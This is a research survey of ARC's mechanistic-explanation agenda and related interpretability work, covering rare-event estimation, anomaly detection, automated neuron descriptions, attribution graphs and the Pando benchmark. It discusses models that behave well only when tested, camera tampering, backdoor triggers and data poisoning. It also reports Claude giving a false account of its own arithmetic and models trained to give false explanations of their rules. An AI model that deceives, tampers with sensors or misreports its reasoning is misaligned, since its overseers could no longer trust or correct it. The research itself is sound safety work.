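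Two other findings in the survey bear on whether ARC was wrong. One contestant, kaileh57, used an idealised model of the networks to give a computer-assisted proof that no fixed set of points with non-negative weights could improve on the best known set of the same size by more than about 0.02 per cent. Another, trim_qewas, replaced the estimated means and covariances at every layer with the true ones and scored 0.55 in the table's units, better than any entry there. A mechanistic method that tracked the covariances accurately enough, with little enough computation, could therefore beat these entries. Phase 1 doesn't refute ARC's claim, which was about the best possible algorithms. The contest does show that sampling was easier to improve than cumulant propagation at this depth, at least in the time available.

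### Phase 2 and the official results

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width returned to 1/64. The new budget again allowed about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd also required contestants to do all their calculations through its counting software, which stopped them from using faster outside code.

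*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early Phase 2 write-up, suggests that the two approaches may work best together. Its entry gives a weight of 0.75 to a version of covariance propagation and 0.25 to sampling. The paper reports a score about 25 per cent below its baseline on 100 public networks, using 9 per cent of the budget. The two methods make different errors, some of which cancel in the combined estimate.

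AIcrowd does not seem to have published official results for either phase. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd has said it will publish a report with a final ranking and a classification of the methods.

The final ranking could differ from the public one because the prizes will depend on tests with networks that contestants haven't seen. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a discussion on AIcrowd's forum, a contestant pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but different amounts on the public ones. This raised the suspicion that its designers had fitted it to the public networks. jamesrahenry also reports that two entries with scores far better than any published method could explain disappeared from the public ranking after a final rescoring.

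### Whether fixed test points are mechanistic

The entry by skye_nygaard passes ARC's rule of thumb because it uses the same fixed set of points for every network, with no random or pseudorandom choice. The entry by skibidi toilet works in almost the same way but fails the rule because it rotates the points at random for each network. That rotation seems unlikely to determine whether someone has understood a network.

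ARC's other descriptions of mechanistic methods mostly suggest that methods using fixed points don't qualify. In the contest announcement, ARC equated being mechanistic with avoiding black-box sampling, and a method that chooses its points without looking at the weights and then observes the outputs is close to black-box. In its work on random products, ARC contrasted a mechanistic summary of a function with a list of the function's values at random points. The wide-network paper also treated evenly spread points as a form of sampling.

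The case where a network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs leads to the same answer. If a network returned 1 at all 66,048 points, these entries would give an average of 1, whether or not there was reason to think the other inputs were similar.

However, if a function is a polynomial of degree five or lower, its average over the designed points must equal its average over the whole sphere. This doesn't require assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, just as two points are enough to determine a straight line. The method is therefore justified by deduction for about a third of the variation in these networks, and for the rest it relies on the tested directions being typical, as ordinary sampling does.

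The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) allow for such mixtures. ARC gives priority to mechanistic methods and is less interested in heavy use of sampling, but it is interested in clever sampling that relies on "interesting structural observations". The designed points seem to qualify because they exploit the symmetry of the sphere and the absence of constant terms in the networks, though neither fact gives any information about a particular network's weights.

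A stronger reason to exclude designed points is that they can miss the rare events whose probability ARC wanted a mechanistic method to estimate. They are good at estimating an average to which most inputs contribute a little. But all 66,048 points would probably miss a failure that affects one input in ten million, and the estimated probability would then be zero. Cumulant propagation can give a nonzero estimate for an event that no run has produced.

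## “Barack Obama” in GPT-2: explaining networks trained on real data

The networks in the estimation contest had random weights, so they had learned nothing to explain. The networks that find the second-largest number did learn something, but their task has an exact mathematical definition, and in principle mathematics can explain everything they do. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains many facts that can't be derived from mathematics.

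GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, will probably continue the word "Barack" with "Obama". The network associates the two words because "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training text. The history behind that pattern, including Obama's election as American president in 2008, the economic conditions that helped him win, and the causes of those conditions, doesn't explain anything inside GPT-2.

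Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who was troubled by the Hadamard conjecture, calls this an empirical regularity. He thinks an explanation of the network can't and shouldn't go further than that. In 2025 he wrote that such facts may be the central question for ARC's research and where it is most likely to fail.

### Which facts to take as given

ARC hopes that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, but "Barack Obama" shows that this needs an exception for empirical regularities. If the exception is too broad, though, the explanations become useless. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. Someone could call that an empirical regularity too, since the training text presumably contains many polite requests followed by good behaviour. But that explanation would apply equally to a reliable model and to one that behaves well only when it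 detects a test, and ARC wants explanations mainly to tell those two apart.

The procedure therefore has to accept the first fact as an axiom and break down the second. Matolcsi says that if the model is deceptive, the explanation should show that the model seeks power and that behaving well in tests helps it get power.

ARC hoped to find a score for explanations that reflects how much each part matters, rather than draw a fixed line between the two kinds of fact. It would limit the search for an explanation to some percentage of the computation used in training. The search would explain the easiest and most important things first and, with luck, cover everything that could hide deception before reaching the limit. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a score.

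### Apples and the Moon

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts, but nothing in its weights connects them. Most people would prefer an explanation that derives both from a law of gravity to one that just lists them. The law would also seem to be the better explanation under surprise accounting, since it leaves fewer coincidences than two separate facts.

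A score that rewards this would lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics. Training never produced that discovery, so the compute used in training doesn't limit how much the search might need to make it. The search could run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate a model's reasoning from its picture of the world and explain only the reasoning. Some facts about the world also matter for safety. For example, estimating how often a signal to start a coup would appear when the model is used requires knowing what the model has learned about the conditions of its use. A model's reasoning may also have quirks that nothing in the model accounts for, as human psychology does.

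The remaining option is a score that rewards an explanation only for explaining what the model itself could explain. Matolcsi worries that this idea may have no exact meaning. It certainly has none for a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest number, so ARC's work on such networks doesn't help it define the score.

ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe. Given enough time, a weaker, trusted model might judge whether a stronger model's proposed action was catastrophic. It would be too slow to check every action, but researchers could treat the two models as a single network and explain only why that network rarely outputs "catastrophic". The search could then ignore apples and the Moon unless they affected the verdict. Matolcsi accepts that this might make the search easier to direct, but says ARC had no plan for tracing what matters back through the trusted model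 into the stronger one.

### Goals and outside tools

People often explain events by citing someone's goals. Matolcsi expects to find food on a shop's shelves because the staff are fairly competent and it's their job to put it there, even though he doesn't know where they buy it or how it arrives. He thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, so formal explanations will have to cite goals too.

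This is dangerous when the agent is the AI system under examination. Suppose a system guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through cameras. The explanation "the system is competent, and its goal is for the cameras to show the diamond" accounts for the pictures equally well whether the diamond is safe or the system has tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises if the system hires people or designs another AI system to do part of the work. Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would allow an explanation to depend on goals.

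Models that use tools are hard to explain for a different reason. If a model answers questions well by running Python programs and searching the web, its accuracy depends partly on the Python interpreter working and on many web pages being correct, and neither fact is in the model's weights. ARC concluded that an explanation need only contain as much about the outside world as the model does. But such an explanation might account for the accuracy implied by the model's picture of the world, which could differ from its real accuracy if a website it relies on is wrong. ARC wanted to explain the real accuracy, and Matolcsi could not see how an explanation limited in this way could do that.

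### Answers to Matolcsi

One commenter replied that ordinary training has already solved a similar problem. Before language models existed, a sceptic could have objected that a network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and that nobody had told it which facts to derive from a general rule and which to memorise, like Obama's name. Without being told, the network learned a workable mixture of rules and memorised facts as gradient descent lowered the loss. With the right score, a search for explanations might sort facts in the same way, taking as axioms only what training had treated as axioms. The commenter hoped that deception would not be among them.

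The analogy is a good reason to think that nobody has to draw the line by hand. But training had a measurable target, the loss on real text, and ARC has no equivalent for explanations. The analogy also doesn't answer Matolcsi's concern about scheming that contributes nothing to a model's performance, because nothing would direct a search with the same priorities as training toward such scheming.

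Hilton first defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected it to be useful for something even if ARC's particular plans failed. Matolcsi replied that even this framework would have to deal with empirical regularities, unless ARC only wanted to explain algorithmic networks one at a time.

After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application can avoid the problem, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which he did not find especially compelling. Using another network to generate realistic inputs would make the whole question formal, but that network would also have learned from real data and would need to be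 explained too.

Hilton still thinks dealing with empirical regularities is no harder than formalising explanations, and expects the problem to become more concrete once explanations have been formalised. This order of work is sensible, but it leaves Matolcsi's objection unanswered for now.

Winer gave a more substantial answer in his 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center. Researchers have to count how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework and how often for advice about relationships, because they can't deduce it. Winer argues that counting is safe here because nothing has optimised nature to fool us, whereas gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to us and quite possibly to fool us. Researchers can therefore sample the data, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. He notes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone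 plants misleading examples in the training data.

A simple case shows the benefit of this division of labour. Suppose the inputs are numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, and a model fails whenever its input is above 3. If the centre is 0, the failure rate is 0.135 per cent. A researcher who runs the model on 100 observed inputs will see no failures 87 per cent of the time and estimate a rate of zero. A researcher who uses the same inputs only to estimate the centre, then calculates the failure rate from it, will typically get between 0.10 and 0.19 per cent. With either method, doubling the data roughly halves the squared error, but the second method's error is much smaller for the same amount of data. The second method works only if the inputs follow a bell curve. Winer accepts that some such assumption is probably necessary, and it is much harder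 to make one for text.

His answer deals well with the two cases Matolcsi began with. It is fine to learn by counting that "Obama" follows "Barack", because that is a fact about text. But no number of successful tests can establish that a model behaves well when asked, because that is a fact about the model. The answer doesn't help with apples and the Moon, where the problem is how much effort to spend connecting facts the model has already learned. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now sees it as a series of bounded technical questions.

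### Advice for a trained network

A mechanistic method needs no advice for random networks. Hilton said in his 2025 talk that trained networks will be "much harder", because the method has to find and use all the structure that training put in them.

An extreme example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. There may be no efficient way to tell from the weights whether a model has one. An algorithm given advice that identified the backdoor might be able to estimate how often the trigger would occur. In ARC's conjecture, advice is a string of bits with no particular format. In the algorithms ARC has written so far, the advice might be something like a table of weights broken down into simpler patterns.

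Winer's best guess is that advice for trained networks should be a kind of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It had no training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. This description is very short, but using it means repeating all of the training. A longer program might produce the same weights in less time, and a still longer one in even less. Winer suggests that the advice might be the whole series of programs.

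The aim is to find a class of networks in which an unusual network is typical. AlphaZero's weights would be very unusual for a random draw from all possible weights, so an estimator designed for random networks would fail on them. But they may be ordinary among the weights that a particular process tends to produce, and an estimator could then presume that whatever is still random is independent. Similarly, the 15-gate circuit was one in millions among all circuits of its shape, but typical of those in which one half mirrors the other.

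AlphaZero is a convenient example because it has no empirical regularities like "Barack Obama". A program that reproduced GPT-2 would have to include the text GPT-2 learned from. The program would then correctly treat "Barack Obama" as part of the data and not something to explain. But OpenAI used about 40 gigabytes of text, several times the size of GPT-2's weights, so the description would be longer than the network it was supposed to compress.

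### The cost of finding an explanation

In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gave a reason to hope that finding an explanation is no harder than training the model. If explanations never need more parameters than the models they explain, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together in GPT-3's output would need at most 175 billion. Nobody could read an explanation with 175 billion parameters, but a computer could search for one.

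If a developer had found the model by trying settings at random, finding an explanation of the same size at random should take no longer. If the developer had instead made small random changes and kept the ones that helped, the explanation would only have to be updated with each change to the model, by no more than the size of that change. Gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but ARC thought it very plausible that the argument would extend to it.

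ARC pointed out that the assumption about size is false in general. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, which takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can create correlations between distant cells. A correlation might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, whose description is longer than the rule. But the pattern can only create a large correlation if it often appears by chance when the grid runs, so a search that uses as much computation as running the grid should find it. ARC instead claimed that finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model and running it.

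The argument needs more than a limit on size, because a random search takes longer when there are fewer right answers to find. Training may succeed because a vast number of settings work about equally well, but there might be only one good explanation of the result.

ARC had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample, and called this step a natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan. Christiano estimates that the corresponding assumption is less likely than not to hold, which suggests that the risk remains after four years of work.

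### Scrambled programs

Cryptography gives us reason to doubt that any method could explain every finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling a program so that the program still works, but nobody with realistic computing power can learn more about the original from the scrambled code than from running it. A neural network is a program, so someone could in principle scramble one this way, and studying its weights would then be hopeless.

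This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary training produces scrambled networks. But ARC wants a method that would work even against an adversary, so it plans to record structure during training. Whenever the model learned a new fact, the advice would gain that fact too. Suppose a model learned something people didn't know, that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. An estimator given that fact could identify a plan to use those chemicals as catastrophic. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that people have reason to trust.

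To keep such a record, researchers would have to follow training from the beginning. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, which probably takes most of the computation, and then train it for particular jobs. Matolcsi points out that researchers would have to start the explanation in the first stage, before anyone knew which behaviour it would need to explain. It would have to cover the model's general ability to predict text well enough for researchers to adapt the explanation later. A company might also tell ARC that it was only doing further training on an old model, and then nobody would have a record of how the old model acquired its abilities. Matolcsi thinks this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

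### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in language models before it turned to random networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The rare event was a particular token, such as "tree", getting the highest score.

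The researchers used eight kinds of artificial input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. The tokens in each input were independent of one another. For each kind of input, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

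Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution, it counts for a thousandth as much. Writing *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for an input's probability under the old and new distributions:

probability of the event = average, over inputs drawn from *q*, of (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)) × (1 if the event happens, 0 if not)

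The simpler method made individual tokens more common if they tended to raise the target's score. It can't account for combinations of tokens, such as when a target scores highly only if the last two tokens are the same. The other method changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high target score.

The other two methods ran the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolated, rather than looking for inputs that produced the target. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, called quadratic logit decomposition, split the final activations from each run into two parts and assumed they were independent. It could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting method removed the need to check each one.

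The two importance sampling methods, which searched for actual examples, did best. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the simpler one was better on smaller models and the random walk was better on larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant. The decomposition was far from a full test of ARC's approach, because it used only the last activations. Hilton said the methods ARC hopes for would do much more with the layers in between.

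ARC still preferred extrapolation because a search can fail completely. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can find an input whose first 200 output bits are all zeros, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of such an output as zero. Treating the bits as coin tosses gives 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A dangerous model could have a trigger that is just as hard to find.

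### What later experiments found

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that the ranking of the methods depended on how they scored the estimates. The original score gave an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula. Fitting it required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The methods that searched for inputs often found none for the rarest targets, so without the adjustment their estimates were zero.

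Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that explores possible activations and approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, for example, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. The decomposition did better when the score penalized underestimates severely, because it tends to overestimate. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

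These results make working with activations look more promising than it did in 2024. But the new method relies on an approximate description of the activations, which may include some that no real text could produce. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on networks with at most four layers.

Researchers have applied improved forms of sampling to larger models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often a model's random choices of words would lead to a rare output. They altered the model's weights to make that output common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change, as in importance sampling. They tested the method on more than 300 events, using the smallest GPT-2 and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method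 was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95 per cent of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

That is a large practical gain, and it didn't require anyone to explain how the models work. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the event can happen in ways that the altered model rarely produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, from October 2026, describes the field as still at an early stage.

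### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also produce a good result in a bad way, like the robot arm that only appeared to grasp the ball. ARC uses the term "mechanistic anomaly detection" for catching such cases by comparing the explanation of a new success with the explanations of trusted ones.

In ARC's 2022 example, a model predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. It might predict this because a person is standing there, or because someone is about to tamper with the camera. ARC deliberately simplified the case by imagining a single neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera. The explanation for the trusted examples would involve that neuron. If the model predicted a face while the neuron was inactive, the explanation would not cover the prediction, and the system could raise an alarm. ARC doesn't expect real models to be so simple, but argues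 that the task is the same however the model represents people.

False alarms are one of the objections that worry Hilton most. A language model learns a huge number of empirical regularities, and a good answer may depend on one that played no part in the trusted examples. An alarm that goes off at every unfamiliar reason for an answer would therefore flag harmless facts as well as tampering.

There also has to be an efficient way to tell the good cases from the bad ones. ARC suggested studying this with tests for prime numbers. One simple test of whether *n* is prime raises another number to the power *n* − 1 and checks whether the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. A prime passes for every number that it doesn't divide. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every number that shares no factor with it. It passes for a different reason than a prime does, and mathematicians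 have devised better tests that separate the two cases. ARC wanted to know whether a machine could find a better test by starting from the simple one.

If no efficient method could separate good cases from bad ones, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to teach a system the difference. In 2022, ARC had neither a strong argument that such a method always exists nor a convincing counterexample. In 2026, Winer wrote that he could not "even begin to articulate" how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could explain it either.

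## Large language models: automating the human interpreter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is willing to accept explanations that only an algorithm could read. Most other researchers in the field still want explanations in words, but a large language model has far more parts than people have time to study. Some of these researchers therefore use one language model to study the parts of another and describe them in English.

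### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the usual procedure in 2023, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its steps. GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was especially active, with the neuron's activation shown beside each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. It then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Given only that description and some new text, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect match scores 1, and a useless description scores about 0.

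Suppose a neuron's activation in "The train left Paris for Rome" is 9 on "Paris", 3 on "Rome" and 0 on the other words. Given the description "capital cities", GPT-4 might predict 8 for both cities, which scores 0.85. Given "the word Paris", it might predict 8 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", which scores 0.94. The procedure would select the narrower description without any human judgement, even though that description doesn't account for the neuron's response to "Rome".

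OpenAI ran this procedure on all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, but fell when the model under study was larger.

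Even a high-scoring description leaves out a lot, because it covers what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions more strictly, by checking whether a neuron was active on every text about the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

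### Better descriptions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe briefly. Many researchers now describe features instead, hoping that each has one meaning. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

Researchers have also improved the descriptions in several ways, listed in *Circuit Insights* (2025). One team sorted a feature's strongest examples into five groups and wrote a separate description for each. Another found that descriptions improved when they accounted for the outputs a feature promotes as well as the inputs that activate it.

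Other researchers train a model specifically to explain features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the explaining model receives a feature directly, where it would normally receive a word, and learns to describe it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also trains its explaining models. In one of its tests, another language model writes text that fits a description, and the researchers check whether the text activates the feature. This is a harder test than predicting activations on existing text, because a description that happens to fit a few excerpts is unlikely to produce new ones that activate the feature.

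*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices about how to set up the procedure account for most of the variation in the scores. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things when it comes from different teams.

Cammarata recently estimated that most neurons in GPT-2 XL, the network OpenAI studied in 2023, have one main meaning. If he is right, many of the low scores in OpenAI's study came from poor descriptions rather than from neurons with several unrelated meanings.

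Automated description comes close to meeting two of the three demands on a precise explanation. The same procedure runs on any language model, and the compute it needs should stay manageable because the number of neurons grows more slowly than the compute needed for training. Even so, OpenAI called its version "quite compute intensive". Automated description does worse on the third demand, that an explanation can be checked. Each description has a score, but 307,200 good descriptions would not be enough to estimate how often GPT-2 makes a particular mistake, because that requires knowing how the parts work together.

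### Tracing how Claude adds two numbers

Attribution graphs are an attempt to show this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first build a replacement model, in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the original model's MLP layers. The transcoder consists of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They train it to produce nearly the same outputs as the layers it replaces.

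In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their replacement model had 30 million features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the connections that hardly mattered. They then manually grouped features with similar meanings and labeled each group, producing a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

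The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. For example, Claude correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. Some features compute the rough size of the answer. They respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and activate a feature for sums near 92. Other features compute the last digit. They respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

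The last-digit path does addition modulo 10, but Claude seems to have memorised the table for single digits instead of calculating with circles. The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate, because if its estimate is within 4 of the right answer, the last digit is enough to determine the answer exactly.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the standard school method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph matched this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. An auditor who relied on Claude's account would have had a fluent but false explanation of how it reached the correct answer.

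The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one case, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. That result would be hard to explain if the label "6 plus 9" were just a convenient description of some examples.

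### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample, and even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the loss occurs because the replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly. At each point, the researchers add an error node, a number that makes up the difference but has no interpretation. If much of an answer passes through error nodes, the graph shows how much of the explanation is missing but not what the missing part is.

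The replacement model also leaves the attention layers unchanged. It copies the attention pattern from the original model's run on the same prompt and treats it as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why it moved.

Because the error nodes and attention patterns change from prompt to prompt, each graph explains only one answer. The graph for 36 plus 59 doesn't show how often Claude adds two-digit numbers correctly. To calculate that, you would need to know how often, across all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, the rough path is too far off for the last digit to correct it. The researchers plotted individual features over all those pairs, which provides data for such an estimate, but they weren't trying to make one.

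Attribution graphs have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to automated descriptions on the three demands. Their claims about mechanisms are easier to check, because a researcher can change a feature and see what happens. But the method is far from a general procedure, since a person still groups the features, chooses the labels and decides whether the result is satisfying.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict a model?

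An explanation that truly describes a model should help someone to predict it. This is hard to test fairly, because a person with an interpretability tool can also learn a great deal by just talking to the model. In April 2026, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, published a test that separates the two. (Ziqian Zhong had earlier led the work on the pizza algorithm.)

They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its price, colour and horsepower. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts, and a third learned no explanation.

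Another language model, GPT-5.1, was then given ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
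| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model's explanations of itself were truthful, they worked better than any internal tool. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients and relevance patching, which improved predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. SAE features and circuit tracing, the methods meant to produce readable explanations, gave no reliable benefit.

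Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason by looking at what the tools measured. Relevance patching gave high scores mainly to facts that the hidden rule used. The scores from most other tools depended more on which fact it was than on whether the rule used it. The SAE features did no better than chance at separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones, so the problem is unlikely to be just that GPT-5.1 failed to use good information.

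On the models with false explanations, a simple program with no access to a model's insides did about as well as relevance patching, one of the successful tools. The program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote, and it predicted 78.5 per cent of decisions correctly. It did have an advantage, because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

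The test is limited evidence against readable explanations. The models were small, training planted a single artificial rule in each, and the researchers used ready-made features for Gemma. Features trained on the altered models might have done better. But a real audit would be harder in most ways, since nobody would know what form the hidden rule took or whether there was one.

### AI agents as researchers

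Using the same benchmark, Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop a better method than these tools for predicting the models. It worked for about 25 hours, tried 78 variants and used about $600 of computing. People managed the process and encouraged the agent but gave no advice about methods.

The final version combined relevance patching with better prompts and a program that proposed candidate rules. It beat relevance patching by one or two percentage points, which is mostly within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 other ideas, including several that used SAE features, and found no new kind of internal evidence. Automating the search evidently helps less when nobody has yet invented the right tool.

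Agents seem more useful for explaining a part of a network that someone has already located. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gave agents a circuit and asked them to work out what each component does. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted the evidence. They were worse at testing their proposals, because they left out necessary experiments or made mistakes in the code. The paper recommends using agents as assistants to human researchers and keeping failed experiments visible.

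Coding errors will probably become rarer as models improve. Incomplete tests are more worrying. The wrong account of the card-shuffling networks was plausible but weakly tested, and people took some time to discover that it was wrong.

Automated researchers are also hard to grade. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined whether an agent could reproduce six published analyses of circuits, a common way of testing research agents. But an agent may have read the published analysis during training and could then repeat the answer without doing the research. An agent might also lose marks for a good explanation that differs from the published one, since a network can have many circuits that do the same job.

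### How hard it is to find a circuit

Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, suggests that no agent, however capable, could find the right circuit in every network. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets that could be a circuit, which is too many to try, and for many versions of the problem there is probably no shortcut that always works.

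Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could also tell quickly whether any logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. For any such puzzle, we can build a network in which one neuron is active only when the input solves the puzzle, and the output copies that neuron. If the puzzle has no solution, the neuron is always inactive and the smallest circuit leaves it out. Otherwise, the circuit must include it.

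In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) systematically studied circuit discovery in MLPs. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, in several cases even when an approximate answer would be enough. They also found that some more modest questions about circuits have efficient solutions.

These results, like those on scrambled programs, concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that succeeds on every possible network, but not one that succeeds on the networks that training produces. Programs routinely solve large practical logic puzzles even though the general problem is intractable, because practical puzzles have structure that the programs can use.

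The results imply that no fast method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network, however intelligent the interpreter is. They give ARC another reason to record structure during training. Researchers who want readable circuits can also change the network so that its circuits are easier to find.

### Networks built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

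The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed part with its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

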